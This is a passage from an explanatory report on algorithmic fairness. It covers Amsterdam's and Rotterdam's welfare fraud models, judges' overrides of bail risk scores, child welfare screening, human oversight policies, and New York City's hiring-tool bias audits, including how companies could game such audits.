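Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. The project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted to test the model for about another year but acknowledged that the city could not rule out that it discriminated. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. It shelved the whole project in autumn 2024, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

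Women and Dutch nationals, who did worse in the pilot, were also the groups that caseworkers had been more likely to flag wrongly. The model's bias had reversed since its first test and was in the same direction as the caseworkers' bias, but it is unclear whether it was larger or smaller. Lighthouse says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, leaving nothing to compare it with, whereas the Pulitzer Center says a person also reviewed each application.

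### Why the bias reversed

The impossibility theorem concerns conflicts between different measures of the same decisions, so it doesn't explain the reversal in Amsterdam, where the same measure gave opposite results in two sets of applications. Something else must have changed, or the difference was partly chance.

With only 1,600 applications, the gap could well be due to chance. If half came from men and half from women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the relative difference would be 22%. The 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from −0.9 to 5.3 percentage points, so there might be no real difference. If the shares were 30% and 36.6%, the interval would run from 2.0 to 11.2 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. Lighthouse's account gives no confidence intervals. It also compared eight demographic splits, and with eight independent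 comparisons there is about a one in three chance that at least one will look significant by chance alone.

The applicants may also have changed. The test used applications from 2021 and early 2022, during the pandemic, and the pilot took place more than a year later. If sound applications from Dutch people in 2023 more often had features that the model associated with problems, such as several past addresses, the model would have flagged more of them without any change to its rules.

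A change in the share of sound applications alone would not explain the reversal, though. In the example where the city wrongly flags 15% of each group, if 90% of applications from both groups were now sound and the false positive rates stayed at 28% and 37%, the model would wrongly flag 25% of all Dutch applicants and 33% of all non-Dutch applicants. The bias would be against non-Dutch people, the opposite of what the city found.

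Investigations probably increased because the cut-off of 0.56 was too low for a model trained on data in which problems were far more common than among ordinary applicants. Lighthouse thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the cut-off. But that would not necessarily have removed the gaps between groups.

To find the cause, the city could have run both versions of the model on the same new applications and had staff investigate a random sample of applicants. Comparing the two versions would show what the reweighting did, and the random sample would show how often each group's applications were sound. Staff would need to judge the sample without seeing the scores, because otherwise their own bias could affect which flags counted as wrong.

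### Rotterdam

Rotterdam took less care with the model it used from 2017 to 2021 to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version. Lighthouse Reports found that the model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880, yet age influenced the score more than any other input.

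The model's code included a test for whether certain groups were over-represented among the people it flagged, but Rotterdam never ran it. The city did run similar checks, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). It found that some groups were over-represented and removed some proxies, but kept using the system. In 2021, the year the city suspended the model, a city councillor said there was "no bias in both the input and output". That year the city's audit office found that Rotterdam did not evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than older methods (Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie*).

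Lighthouse has more limited evidence on Rotterdam than on Amsterdam. Lighthouse could show that changing only a person's recorded gender to female made Rotterdam's model 1.25 times more likely to flag them. But Rotterdam withheld the results of its investigations, so nobody outside the city could calculate error rates for each group. Amsterdam ran Lighthouse's tests on its own data and returned the totals. This required some trust, and the city could not exactly reproduce its earlier results, but it let outsiders compare several measures without seeing anyone's personal records.

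### Was fairness impossible, or did the testing work?

The failure of Amsterdam's model, which had a badly chosen cut-off, doesn't show that no one can make welfare scoring fair, although some critics concluded that it did. The theorem doesn't show this either, since it applies to caseworkers as well and allows a better model to narrow every gap. Still, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that equal results by nationality could hide unequal treatment of migrant women, for example, or more narrowly of migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. The larger gap for parents suggests that such worries were reasonable.

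De Zwart doubts that a government may legitimately use data about people's past to judge what they will do. This more basic objection does not depend on the pilot, and a perfectly balanced model would not resolve it. Nor would such a model resolve the Participation Council's complaint that the checks were out of proportion to the amount of fraud.

Others see the case as proof that testing works, because the city looked for bias, found it and stopped. This reading has more support. Amsterdam measured its baseline, published its plans, gave journalists access and ended the project after years of work. It kept testing after its chosen measure had improved and acted on the bad result, so it did not game the measure. Rotterdam continued for longer after finding warning signs.

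Amsterdam's tests before the pilot showed no problems with the corrected model. The problems appeared only when the city tried it on new applicants, who could be investigated as a result. An institution that relied on the earlier tests would have deployed the model. Amsterdam could have run the corrected model on new applications without acting on the scores, as it had with the first version, and might have found the same problems without putting anyone at risk.

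Stopping the pilot also returned applicants to a process that the city's own analysis had found biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called it "a decision to go back to the analog process". The city promised a report on caseworkers' biases but postponed it several times. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter prepared for the city council in 2024, the city said that everyone has biases and that it would add random checks to its enforcement work to see whether those biases affected whom it investigated. Such checks could provide the reliable baseline that the pilot lacked.

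De Zwart suggested using the technology instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Fairness measures could still conflict, but a false positive would mean an unnecessary letter rather than a visit from an investigator.

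## Keeping a person in charge of the decision: bail

Amsterdam's model only flagged applications, and city staff decided how to handle them. Institutions often present this arrangement as a safeguard because a person can catch the software's mistakes. But someone who can overrule a score can also bring back the bias it was meant to remove. Much of the best evidence on this comes from US bail decisions. Courts record what defendants do after release, and many assign cases to judges roughly at random, which lets researchers compare judges fairly.

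After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge may set money bail, a sum the defendant must pay to go free. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in Kentucky in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500. The man could not pay it and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. To guide these decisions, many courts give judges a score that predicts pretrial misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again.

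### Judging an algorithm when outcomes are missing

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on past bail cases from New York City and simulated what would have happened if it had made the decisions. It could have jailed up to 42% fewer people with no increase in crime, or jailed as many people as the judges did and cut crime by up to 25%. It could have done so while also reducing racial disparities. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a key problem was that the judges treated noise as useful information.

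Such comparisons face a selective-outcome problem because nobody learns what jailed defendants would have done if released, so nobody can check whether an algorithm would have been right to release one of them. The invented lender has the same problem with the applicants it refused.

Random assignment partly gets around this problem. When judges receive cases at random, their defendants are alike on average, so a lenient judge's results show what would have happened to some of the people a strict judge jailed. In one test, Kleinberg and colleagues took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and had the algorithm pick some of them to jail. They then compared the remaining crime with the crime under stricter judges who had jailed the same share of people.

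### How much of New York's release gap is unjustified

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used random assignment to study judges. New York City judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. Some of that gap could reflect differences in the risk of misconduct, so the economists wanted to compare white and Black defendants who would have behaved the same way if released.

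They first had to estimate each group's average risk, including the people in jail. Suppose that among white defendants, judges who release 70% see misconduct from 11% of those released, judges who release 80% see 14%, and judges who release 90% see 17%. Extending the line through these points to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimated risk of 20% for the whole group. Suppose the same method gives 30% for Black defendants. The table applies these estimates to one invented judge.

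| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would commit misconduct if released (estimated) | 200 | 300 |
| Released | 840 | 760 |
| Released, and commit misconduct | 120 | 165 |
| Release rate of those who would commit misconduct | 120 / 200 = 60% | 165 / 300 = 55% |
| Release rate of those who would not | 720 / 800 = 90% | 595 / 700 = 85% |

The judge's overall gap is 8 points (84% against 76%). But among people who would behave the same way, the gap is 5 points, and the other 3 points come from the difference in average risk. In symbols, if a judge releases a share *R* of a group, a share *m* of those released commit misconduct, and the group's average risk is *μ*, the last two rows are

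*Rm* / *μ* and *R*(1 − *m*) / (1 − *μ*).

In the real data, 4.2 of the 6.8 points, or 62%, remained after this adjustment. Arnold and colleagues call this remainder disparate impact, whether it came from prejudice, beliefs about group averages, or a neutral-looking factor such as criminal history. They estimate that 87% of the judges treated Black defendants worse in this sense, and that stricter judges did so more.

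The estimate depends on extending the line to a release rate that no judge reached, although other ways of extending it gave similar results. It also depends on recorded misconduct being accurate, so if arrest records exaggerate Black defendants' risk, 62% may be too low.

Arnold and colleagues hold bail judges responsible for the disparity and suggest that a policymaker could set targets for the worst of them. They note that private individuals cannot sue under the federal rule on disparate impact in courts, so enforcement falls to federal authorities. Such enforcement is now unlikely because the Justice Department has dropped disparate impact from its civil rights work.

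Replacing the judges with software would not necessarily close the gap. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull tested a machine-learning model trained on New York data that excluded race. It recommended releasing white defendants 8 percentage points more often than Black defendants with identical potential for misconduct. The judges' gap was 4.2 points, but the two figures come from separate analyses and may not be directly comparable. Their follow-up, *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2025), used random assignment to correct for the missing outcomes. The new algorithms eliminated the disparity and predicted misconduct more accurately.

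### Kentucky: the same predictions with new advice

In simulations like these, the court follows the algorithm, but in practice judges often don't. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment and recommended release without money bail for every defendant rated low or moderate risk. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation, the release rate for these defendants rose from 63% to 67%. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen to 100%.

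Even so, the advice had its own effect. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 Kentucky cases from a period when the method of calculating risk stayed the same. The tool added up points from 12 yes-or-no questions, and court staff told the judge by phone whether the total meant low, moderate or high risk. Before June 2011, judges could hear this rating but received no advice on how to use it. The new law added the advice, which a judge could reject by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

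After the change, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. There was no similar rise among high-risk defendants, for whom there was no recommendation. The release rate rose much less, probably in part because many defendants had been able to pay bail before the change.

Albright also compared defendants who scored 13 points, and so got the recommendation, with those who scored 14 and did not. After the law, people just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. But the gap was already 6.5 percentage points when the cut-off separated only the labels "moderate" and "high". The recommendation therefore added about 6.2 percentage points, a rise of roughly 40% on the 16% rate for people who scored 14. Albright puts the effect at 30% to 40% after allowing for the possibility that some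 judges did not ask for the rating before the law made them consider it.

The explanation Albright favours is blame. Suppose a judge expects misconduct with probability *p* and would suffer criticism *b* if it happened. Money bail would keep the defendant in jail with probability *d*, at a cost *c* to the judge. The judge releases the defendant without money bail when

*p* × *b* < *d* × *c*.

If *p* is 0.2, *b* is 8, *d* is 0.5 and *c* is 2, the left side is 1.6 and the right side is 1, so the judge sets money bail. If an official recommendation halves the criticism, the left side falls to 0.8 and the judge releases the defendant, although the prediction has not changed.

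One result suggests that judges were not just learning something new about risk. Among people accused of minor offenses who had no risk factors, whom any judge would have recognised as low-risk, the share who avoided money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points. But Albright did not measure blame directly, and some judges may instead have felt obliged to respect the legislature's wishes.

If Albright is right, some responsibility shifts to whoever sets the recommendation, here the state legislature. The maker of the hospital software that underestimated Black patients' needs had argued that its recommendation was only one of many things a doctor considers. Albright replies that recommendations can strongly affect decisions even when people have plenty of other information, so they deserve scrutiny of their own.

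Judges received the same advice for all defendants with the same score, but white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) found that the advice raised the share of defendants who avoided money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white people and 9.4 points for Black people. Before the law, the two groups avoided money bail at nearly the same rate. Afterwards, Black defendants were 9.3 points less likely to avoid it. If judges had followed every recommendation, the gap would have been 3.3 points, all of it due to differences in scores.

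Individual judges mostly responded to the advice in the same way for Black and white defendants. Three-quarters of the racial difference disappeared once Albright accounted for differences in how judges responded to the law, because judges who saw more Black defendants followed the advice less often. The reason is unclear, since these judges also tended to work in less rural counties. The 2025 version omits these racial results, so they deserve some caution. They are still a case where the movement of bias was measured against a baseline. An audit of the recommendations alone would have missed most of the new gap, which arose when judges chose whether to follow the recommendations.

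### Which judges improve on the algorithm

A judge who departs from an algorithm's recommendation may have information that wasn't available to the algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this with 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

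Comparing misconduct rates alone would penalise lenient judges, who release more people and may therefore take on more risk, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 83% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have followed if the court had released the 83% with the lowest scores. As in the New York study, they used random assignment to fill in the missing outcomes.

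On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. The remaining 10% did better and generally treated white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk more equally than the algorithm did.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones and had no more experience. They were less likely to be former police officers. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail. The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, their release rate for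 other defendants fell by as much as 12 percentage points, according to a chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

Estimates for individual judges are noisy, so the share of judges who beat the algorithm is more certain than which judges they are. But a judge's performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, so it was not just luck. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single rule on overrides will suit every court, and that courts should learn from the best judges and find ways to constrain the worst. On this view, a court that gives all its judges the same freedom to override shares responsibility for the result with them.

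### Equal advice and unequal decisions in New York

New York City's current tool predicts whether people will return to court. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency, which administers it, says the tool was designed to reduce detention and racial disparities while keeping court attendance high. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) compared the tool's advice with judges' decisions in 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release without conditions for 87% of Black people, 88% of Hispanic people and 85% of white people.

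An institution could publish those figures as proof of equal treatment. The table shows what judges did in violent felony cases where the tool had recommended release.

| | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge released without conditions | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| Judge set bail | 44% | 39% | 29% |

The 17-point gap between Black and white people fell to 9 points when the researchers adjusted for factors such as criminal history and housing. The smaller figure may understate the unfairness, because the tool had already taken criminal history and housing into account, and a judge who held them against someone again was counting them twice. Arnold and colleagues warn that this kind of adjustment can hide disparities that arise through the factors it controls for.

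The place of arrest mattered as well. In nonviolent felony cases, judges in the Bronx followed a recommendation to release 72% of the time, while judges in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island did so about 40% of the time.

Unlike the Kentucky research, this study has no baseline from before the tool was introduced. It therefore shows that a gap persisted after equal advice, but not that the tool moved the gap to the judges' decisions. The researchers also could not tell whether judges had looked at the recommendations. Goh and colleagues say the city agencies that created and fund the tool are responsible for informing judges about it. They say court administrators could add guidance, but they leave the final decision to the judge.

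### People who shape the score before a judge sees it

Pretrial officers, as well as judges, can change the result. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) draws on interviews with 74 people who work in or around pretrial services, most of them in Virginia, and on visits to eight jurisdictions. Pretrial officers there interview defendants in jail, calculate the score and pass it to the court. They can formally override its recommendation if they give written reasons, but some also described adjusting what went into the score, which may leave no record.

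Much of this depends on judgement. One question is whether the defendant has a job, and an officer explained how hard it was to decide what counted as one. In one jurisdiction, officers suspected that jail staff falsely reported that defendants had declined interviews, to save the trouble of arranging them. Those defendants then had no score, which a judge could take as a refusal to cooperate.

Interviews can show how such things happen, but not how often. Officers in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied recommended overriding the algorithm in about 8% of cases, nearly always to suggest detention. Riley argues that research and policy focus too much on judges and overlook officers, whose choices the public rarely sees.

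### Child welfare, where overrides narrowed the gap

Overrides do not always favour white people. Riley cites child welfare research suggesting that caseworkers' overrides can reduce racial disparities and improve accuracy. Much of this work concerns Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm helps hotline staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues analysed four years of decisions. They found that the gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children was 9%, and would have been 20% if staff had followed the algorithm alone. Staff said they considered the whole situation and allowed for the tool's limitations.

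A smaller gap does not prove that the decisions were better, because the comparison does not establish which children were in danger. An earlier study of the same hotline, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, looked at accuracy, using a technical fault that had caused the tool to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The researchers conclude that designers of such systems should leave staff room to disagree.

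### Whether a human check protects anyone

Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, thinks that requiring a person to oversee an algorithm can make matters worse. Green reviewed 41 such policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). The paper cites evidence that people are generally bad at noticing and correcting an algorithm's mistakes, so a policy that relies on them to do this offers little protection. But the policy does make a faulty or controversial tool easier to adopt, because officials can reassure the public that a person makes the final decision. When harm follows, the agency and the vendor can blame that person, who may have had no say in choosing the tool.

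In this report's terms, the presence of a human reviewer becomes an evidence measure. An agency can truthfully report that a person approved every decision, whether that person corrected the algorithm's mistakes, added new ones or never looked at its score. Workday offers the same kind of reassurance when it says its tools do not make hiring decisions.

The bail studies support Green's claim that oversight often fails. It failed because judges often overrode the software and most of them chose the wrong cases, not because they simply accepted its recommendations. The studies give less support to the claim that the tool is the main problem, since much of the racial gap in Kentucky and New York arose when judges departed from its advice.

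Defenders of human oversight reply that it works when reviewers have enough time, relevant information and real authority. The child-welfare studies fit this, because hotline staff had information about each family that the algorithm lacked, and some power to act on it. Bail judges had plenty of authority but little time. Kentucky's judges decided over the phone within minutes. In the mid-Atlantic city, hearings usually lasted less than five minutes, and judges had generally decided beforehand from a written report.

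But those conditions cannot be the whole answer, because the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm worked in the same court as the other 90%, with the same reports and powers. They differed in how they used the information. More time might help the rest, or it might give them more opportunity to act on irrelevant details. Judges also get little chance to learn from jailing the wrong person, because that mistake never comes to light.

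Green's own proposal allows for the reply. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and the public would review both. The evidence would have to include results from people doing the actual job, not just a promise of trained reviewers with time to think. Courts that assign cases at random already have much of the data needed to produce such results, and could also use it to tell judges how their overrides turn out.

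## Passing a bias audit

Ben Green would make agencies prove that human oversight works before they rely on it. A bias audit is a different safeguard, in which an outsider measures how a tool treats different groups and someone publishes the result. Once customers, courts or regulators rely on that result, a company gains by improving it, so the result becomes a target and, by Goodhart's law, a less reliable measure of bias.

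New York City's audit law sets no pass mark. Even so, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a field study of the law, employers and developers have strong incentives to aim for an adverse impact ratio of at least 0.8, the four-fifths threshold, because a lower ratio invites scrutiny.

### What New York City requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Since July 2023, employers have not been allowed to use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor must not have helped build the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but the employer has to obtain the audit.

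If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each category and divides it by the rate for the most selected category to get the adverse impact ratio. If the tool scores people, the auditor instead compares the share of each category that scores above the median for the whole sample. The categories are sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The audit does not have to cover age or disability, and the auditor may leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

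The employer must post the rates and ratios on its website, along with the source of the data and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. It must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

The law doesn't set acceptable ratios or require an employer to act on a bad one. In one of the city's examples of a proper audit, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer that posted those figures would meet the audit requirement, though rejected applicants could still sue under other discrimination laws.

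A ratio measured at the median can also miss a disparity among the top scorers. Suppose a tool scores 100 people from group A and 100 from group B, and 50 in each group score above the median. The published ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 16 from group A and 4 from group B, the interview ratio is 4% / 16% = 0.25.

These ratios also don't show whether the tool finds good workers. A tool that picked applicants at random would do well in a New York audit if enough people applied. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that US civil rights law is concerned with whether a screening device measures what the job requires.

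### Employers that publish nothing

The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the tool's score a weight of 50%, with 25% each for an interview and references, must have the tool audited. Another employer using the same software needs no audit if it gives 40% each to the score and the interview and 20% to references. Employers decide for themselves whether the rules cover their use of a tool, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the decision.

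For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not say how many of the other 373 employers had broken the law by not posting an audit. Some may not use an automated hiring tool, and some may have decided that the rules don't cover theirs. Others may have posted a report where nobody could find it, or kept a bad result private to avoid a lawsuit. The researchers call this situation "null compliance" because a missing report doesn't show whether the employer broke the law.

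Employers' discretion may also explain why nearly all the ratios the students found were above 0.8. Suppose 100 employers have their tools audited and 40 get a result below 0.8. If only 2 of those 40 post their results, along with 48 of the other 60, then 96% of the published audits will show a ratio of at least 0.8. Employers have an incentive to stay silent because a published ratio could help someone bring a discrimination case, which can cost far more than the maximum fine. The researchers put that fine at $547,500 a year.

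### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of these audits. This is compatible with the students' finding that nearly all ratios were above 0.8, because each audit contains many ratios. If an audit has 20, and each has an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, the chance that at least one does is

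1 − 0.96<sup>20</sup> = 0.56.

The low ratios all appeared in comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not in the overall comparison of men with women.

The true ratios may differ from the published ones because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool selected *k* of the *n* people known to belong to a group, and *x* people are unidentified, the group's true selection rate lies between

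*k* / (*n* + *x*) and (*k* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

Suppose a tool selects 90 of 200 known members of group B, or 45%, and 50% of the most selected group, so the published ratio is 0.90. If another 100 applicants are unidentified, group B's true rate could be anywhere from 90 / 300 to 190 / 300, and the ratio from 0.60 to 1.27. Under the extreme assumption that all the unidentified people belong to one group, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. When the researchers assumed that they were distributed like everyone else, the share fell to 28%.

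Some audits had no clear connection to anyone's hiring, and 62% did not make clear which job the tool was for. The rules let an auditor use test data when there are too few real records, and 16% of the reports did so. In one case the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, and in another the test data gave every group the same selection rate. More than half of the audits also contained a ratio above 1, which should be impossible under the city's definition.

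Companies advertised the results despite these weaknesses. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor stated whether each tool had "passed" various standards, even where the race or sex of most applicants was missing. The researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool. The word "passed" also suggests that the law sets a passing standard, which it does not.

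### How pooled data can reverse a result

The rules also let an auditor combine records from several employers that use the same tool.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Ratio of B's rate to A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer X | 20 of 200 (10%) | 3 of 50 (6%) | 0.6 |
| Employer Y | 30 of 50 (60%) | 72 of 200 (36%) | 0.6 |
| Both together | 50 of 250 (20%) | 75 of 250 (30%) | 1.5 |

At each employer, people in group B are much less likely to be selected. In the combined data they are much more likely to be selected, because most of them applied to Y, which selects far more people. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. An audit under the city's rules would compare each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate. It would report 1.00 for group B and 0.67 for group A, and readers would wrongly conclude that the tool was biased against group A rather than group B.

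A different mix of applicants would have hidden the problem completely. If 150 people from group A had applied to X and 100 to Y, with the same selection rates, the two employers would have selected 75 of the 250. Both groups would then have had a combined selection rate of 30%, giving a ratio of 1.00.

New York City allows both employers to post the combined figures. An employer that has already used the tool must add its own records to the pool, but it may rely on the pooled audit even if it has three years of data, enough for an audit of its own. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's data its audit contained. They found that reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to share results from the same analyses of tools from the vendor HireVue.

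There is good evidence that combined figures hide real disparities. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4.2 million applications from 2018 to 2022 that the vendor pymetrics screened for 156 employers. Applicants played online games, and pymetrics's models used the results to recommend some of them for each position. Some models screened applicants for more than one company. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

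The researchers then examined each position separately, as US guidelines on job discrimination do. They counted a position as having an adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was unlikely to be due to chance. After they corrected for the number of tests, 10.6% of the positions with enough data had an adverse impact on Black applicants. About 26% of applications from Black applicants went to positions with that impact.

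In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) quotes Bana's explanation that a model could favour a group for warehouse jobs and disfavour it for finance jobs, and "the averages would look balanced". The data don't come from audits under the New York law, and only 40% of applicants gave their race. But the disparities arose even though pymetrics had tried to remove bias from every model.

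Even auditing each position separately would miss another of the study's findings. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendations from the models, more than chance would predict. This is a real but milder case of the problem described earlier, in which a shared model can shut the same person out of many jobs.

### One problem or seventeen

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. That figure counts issues rather than companies,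 and nobody has established that each issue broke the law.

The department relied mainly on complaints but received few. When the state auditors called the city's helpline to report a problem with a hiring tool, 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that staff told one caller to complain to the employer. The low number of complaints was therefore very weak evidence that employers were obeying the law.

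The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including closer checks of published audits, but declined to search for violations beyond complaints or to investigate all 17 issues. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and so gains if employers expect tougher enforcement.

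The department has since become more aggressive in general. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, a larger budget and a new data analysis division, and that algorithmic decision-making is one of its priorities.

### The audit as a game

Better enforcement would not help if a company could manipulate the audit. Researchers study this as a game between an auditor and a company. The auditor queries the tool about a limited number of people, measures the gap between two groups' selection rates, and certifies the tool if the gap is below a threshold. The company wants the certificate but may not want to treat people the way the audit suggests it does.

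Even an honest company presents the auditor with a margin of error. If the auditor samples *n* people at random from each group, and the selection rates are *a* and *b*, the margin at 95% confidence is about

1.96 × √(*a*(1 − *a*) / *n* + *b*(1 − *b*) / *n*).

When rates are near 50%, the margin of error on the gap between two groups is about 14 percentage points with 100 people per group and 7 points with 400. An auditor using a 5-point threshold and the smaller sample could certify a tool with a true gap of 15 points, or refuse one with no gap. How to treat results within the margin is partly a matter of policy, as the impasse between Upstart and its monitor showed.

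#### Choosing the measure

A dishonest company has three more options. The simplest is fairness hacking, which means reporting only a favourable measure or grouping. Suppose an unfair tool has a 30% chance of looking fair on any single measure. With ten independent measures, the chance that it looks fair on at least one is 1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 97%. Real measures overlap, so the true chance would be lower, but still well above 30%.

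The remedy is to set the measure, the groups and the rules for excluding data before anyone sees the results. Local Law 144 largely sets the measure and the groups but leaves employers more freedom over the data.

#### Choosing the sample

Suppose an employer selects 500 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 300 of 1,000 from group B. It gives the auditor all its records for group A, but for group B only the records of the 300 people it selected and 300 of the 700 it rejected. Every record is genuine, but in the auditor's data both groups have a selection rate of 50%.

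An auditor can prevent this by drawing the sample from a complete log of applications. If there is no complete log, a second source of data may show that people are missing. For example, if a job board's records show that half the applicants came from group B, a file with 1,000 people from group A and 600 from group B appears to be missing people from group B.

The employer could restore the balance by deleting 400 people from group A at random. But the 400 people missing from group B were all rejected, and if they had less experience than the rest of group B, the people left in that group will have more experience on average than group B does in the job board's records. A distribution test checks whether such a difference is too large to be due to chance. An employer could defeat the test by choosing records that match on every feature it expects the auditor to check, so the test works best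 on features the employer doesn't expect the auditor to check.

#### Changing the answers

A company can also use one model to answer the auditor and another to answer its users. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, August 2026) calculates how much freedom this gives the company. It assumes the company must keep the same answer for everyone the auditor checked but can change any other answer.

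To widen the gap in favour of group A, the company would approve people in group A whom the certified model refused, and refuse people in group B whom it approved. Let *N* be the number of such people, *B* the number of people the auditor can check, and *s* the size of the larger group. Whichever people the auditor checks, the company can increase the gap by at least

(*N* − *B*) / *s*,

or by zero if *B* is larger than *N*. When the groups are the same size and the auditor chooses as well as possible, this is exactly how much the company can add.

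Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the certified model approves 500 from group A and 400 from group B, a gap of 10 points. Then *N* is 500 + 400 = 900. If the auditor checks 200 people, the company can raise the gap by (900 − 200) / 1,000, or 70 points, to 80 points. To rule out any increase, the auditor would have to check 900 of the 2,000 people.

That assumes the auditor checks only people whose answers the company would want to change. Such a sample would give a misleading picture of the certified model, so Verma and colleagues also consider an auditor whose sample must estimate the model's gap to within a tolerance. This auditor has to spend some checks on people whose answers the company has no reason to change. If the sample contains equal numbers from two groups of equal size, the company can add

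(*N* − ½*B*(1 + *t*)) / *s*,

where *t* is the certified gap plus the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 points, *t* is 0.15, and the company in the example can add 78.5 points instead of 70.

These results favour the company by assuming that it can build any model, doesn't care about accuracy and faces no further checks. A real employer that approved nearly everyone in one group and almost nobody in the other would hire badly, and its staff would probably notice. When the researchers tried the game on three real datasets with ordinary types of model, the company could add less bias than the theory allows. Larger samples reduced this further but did not eliminate it. The paper shows what a company could do, and gives no evidence that any company has done it.

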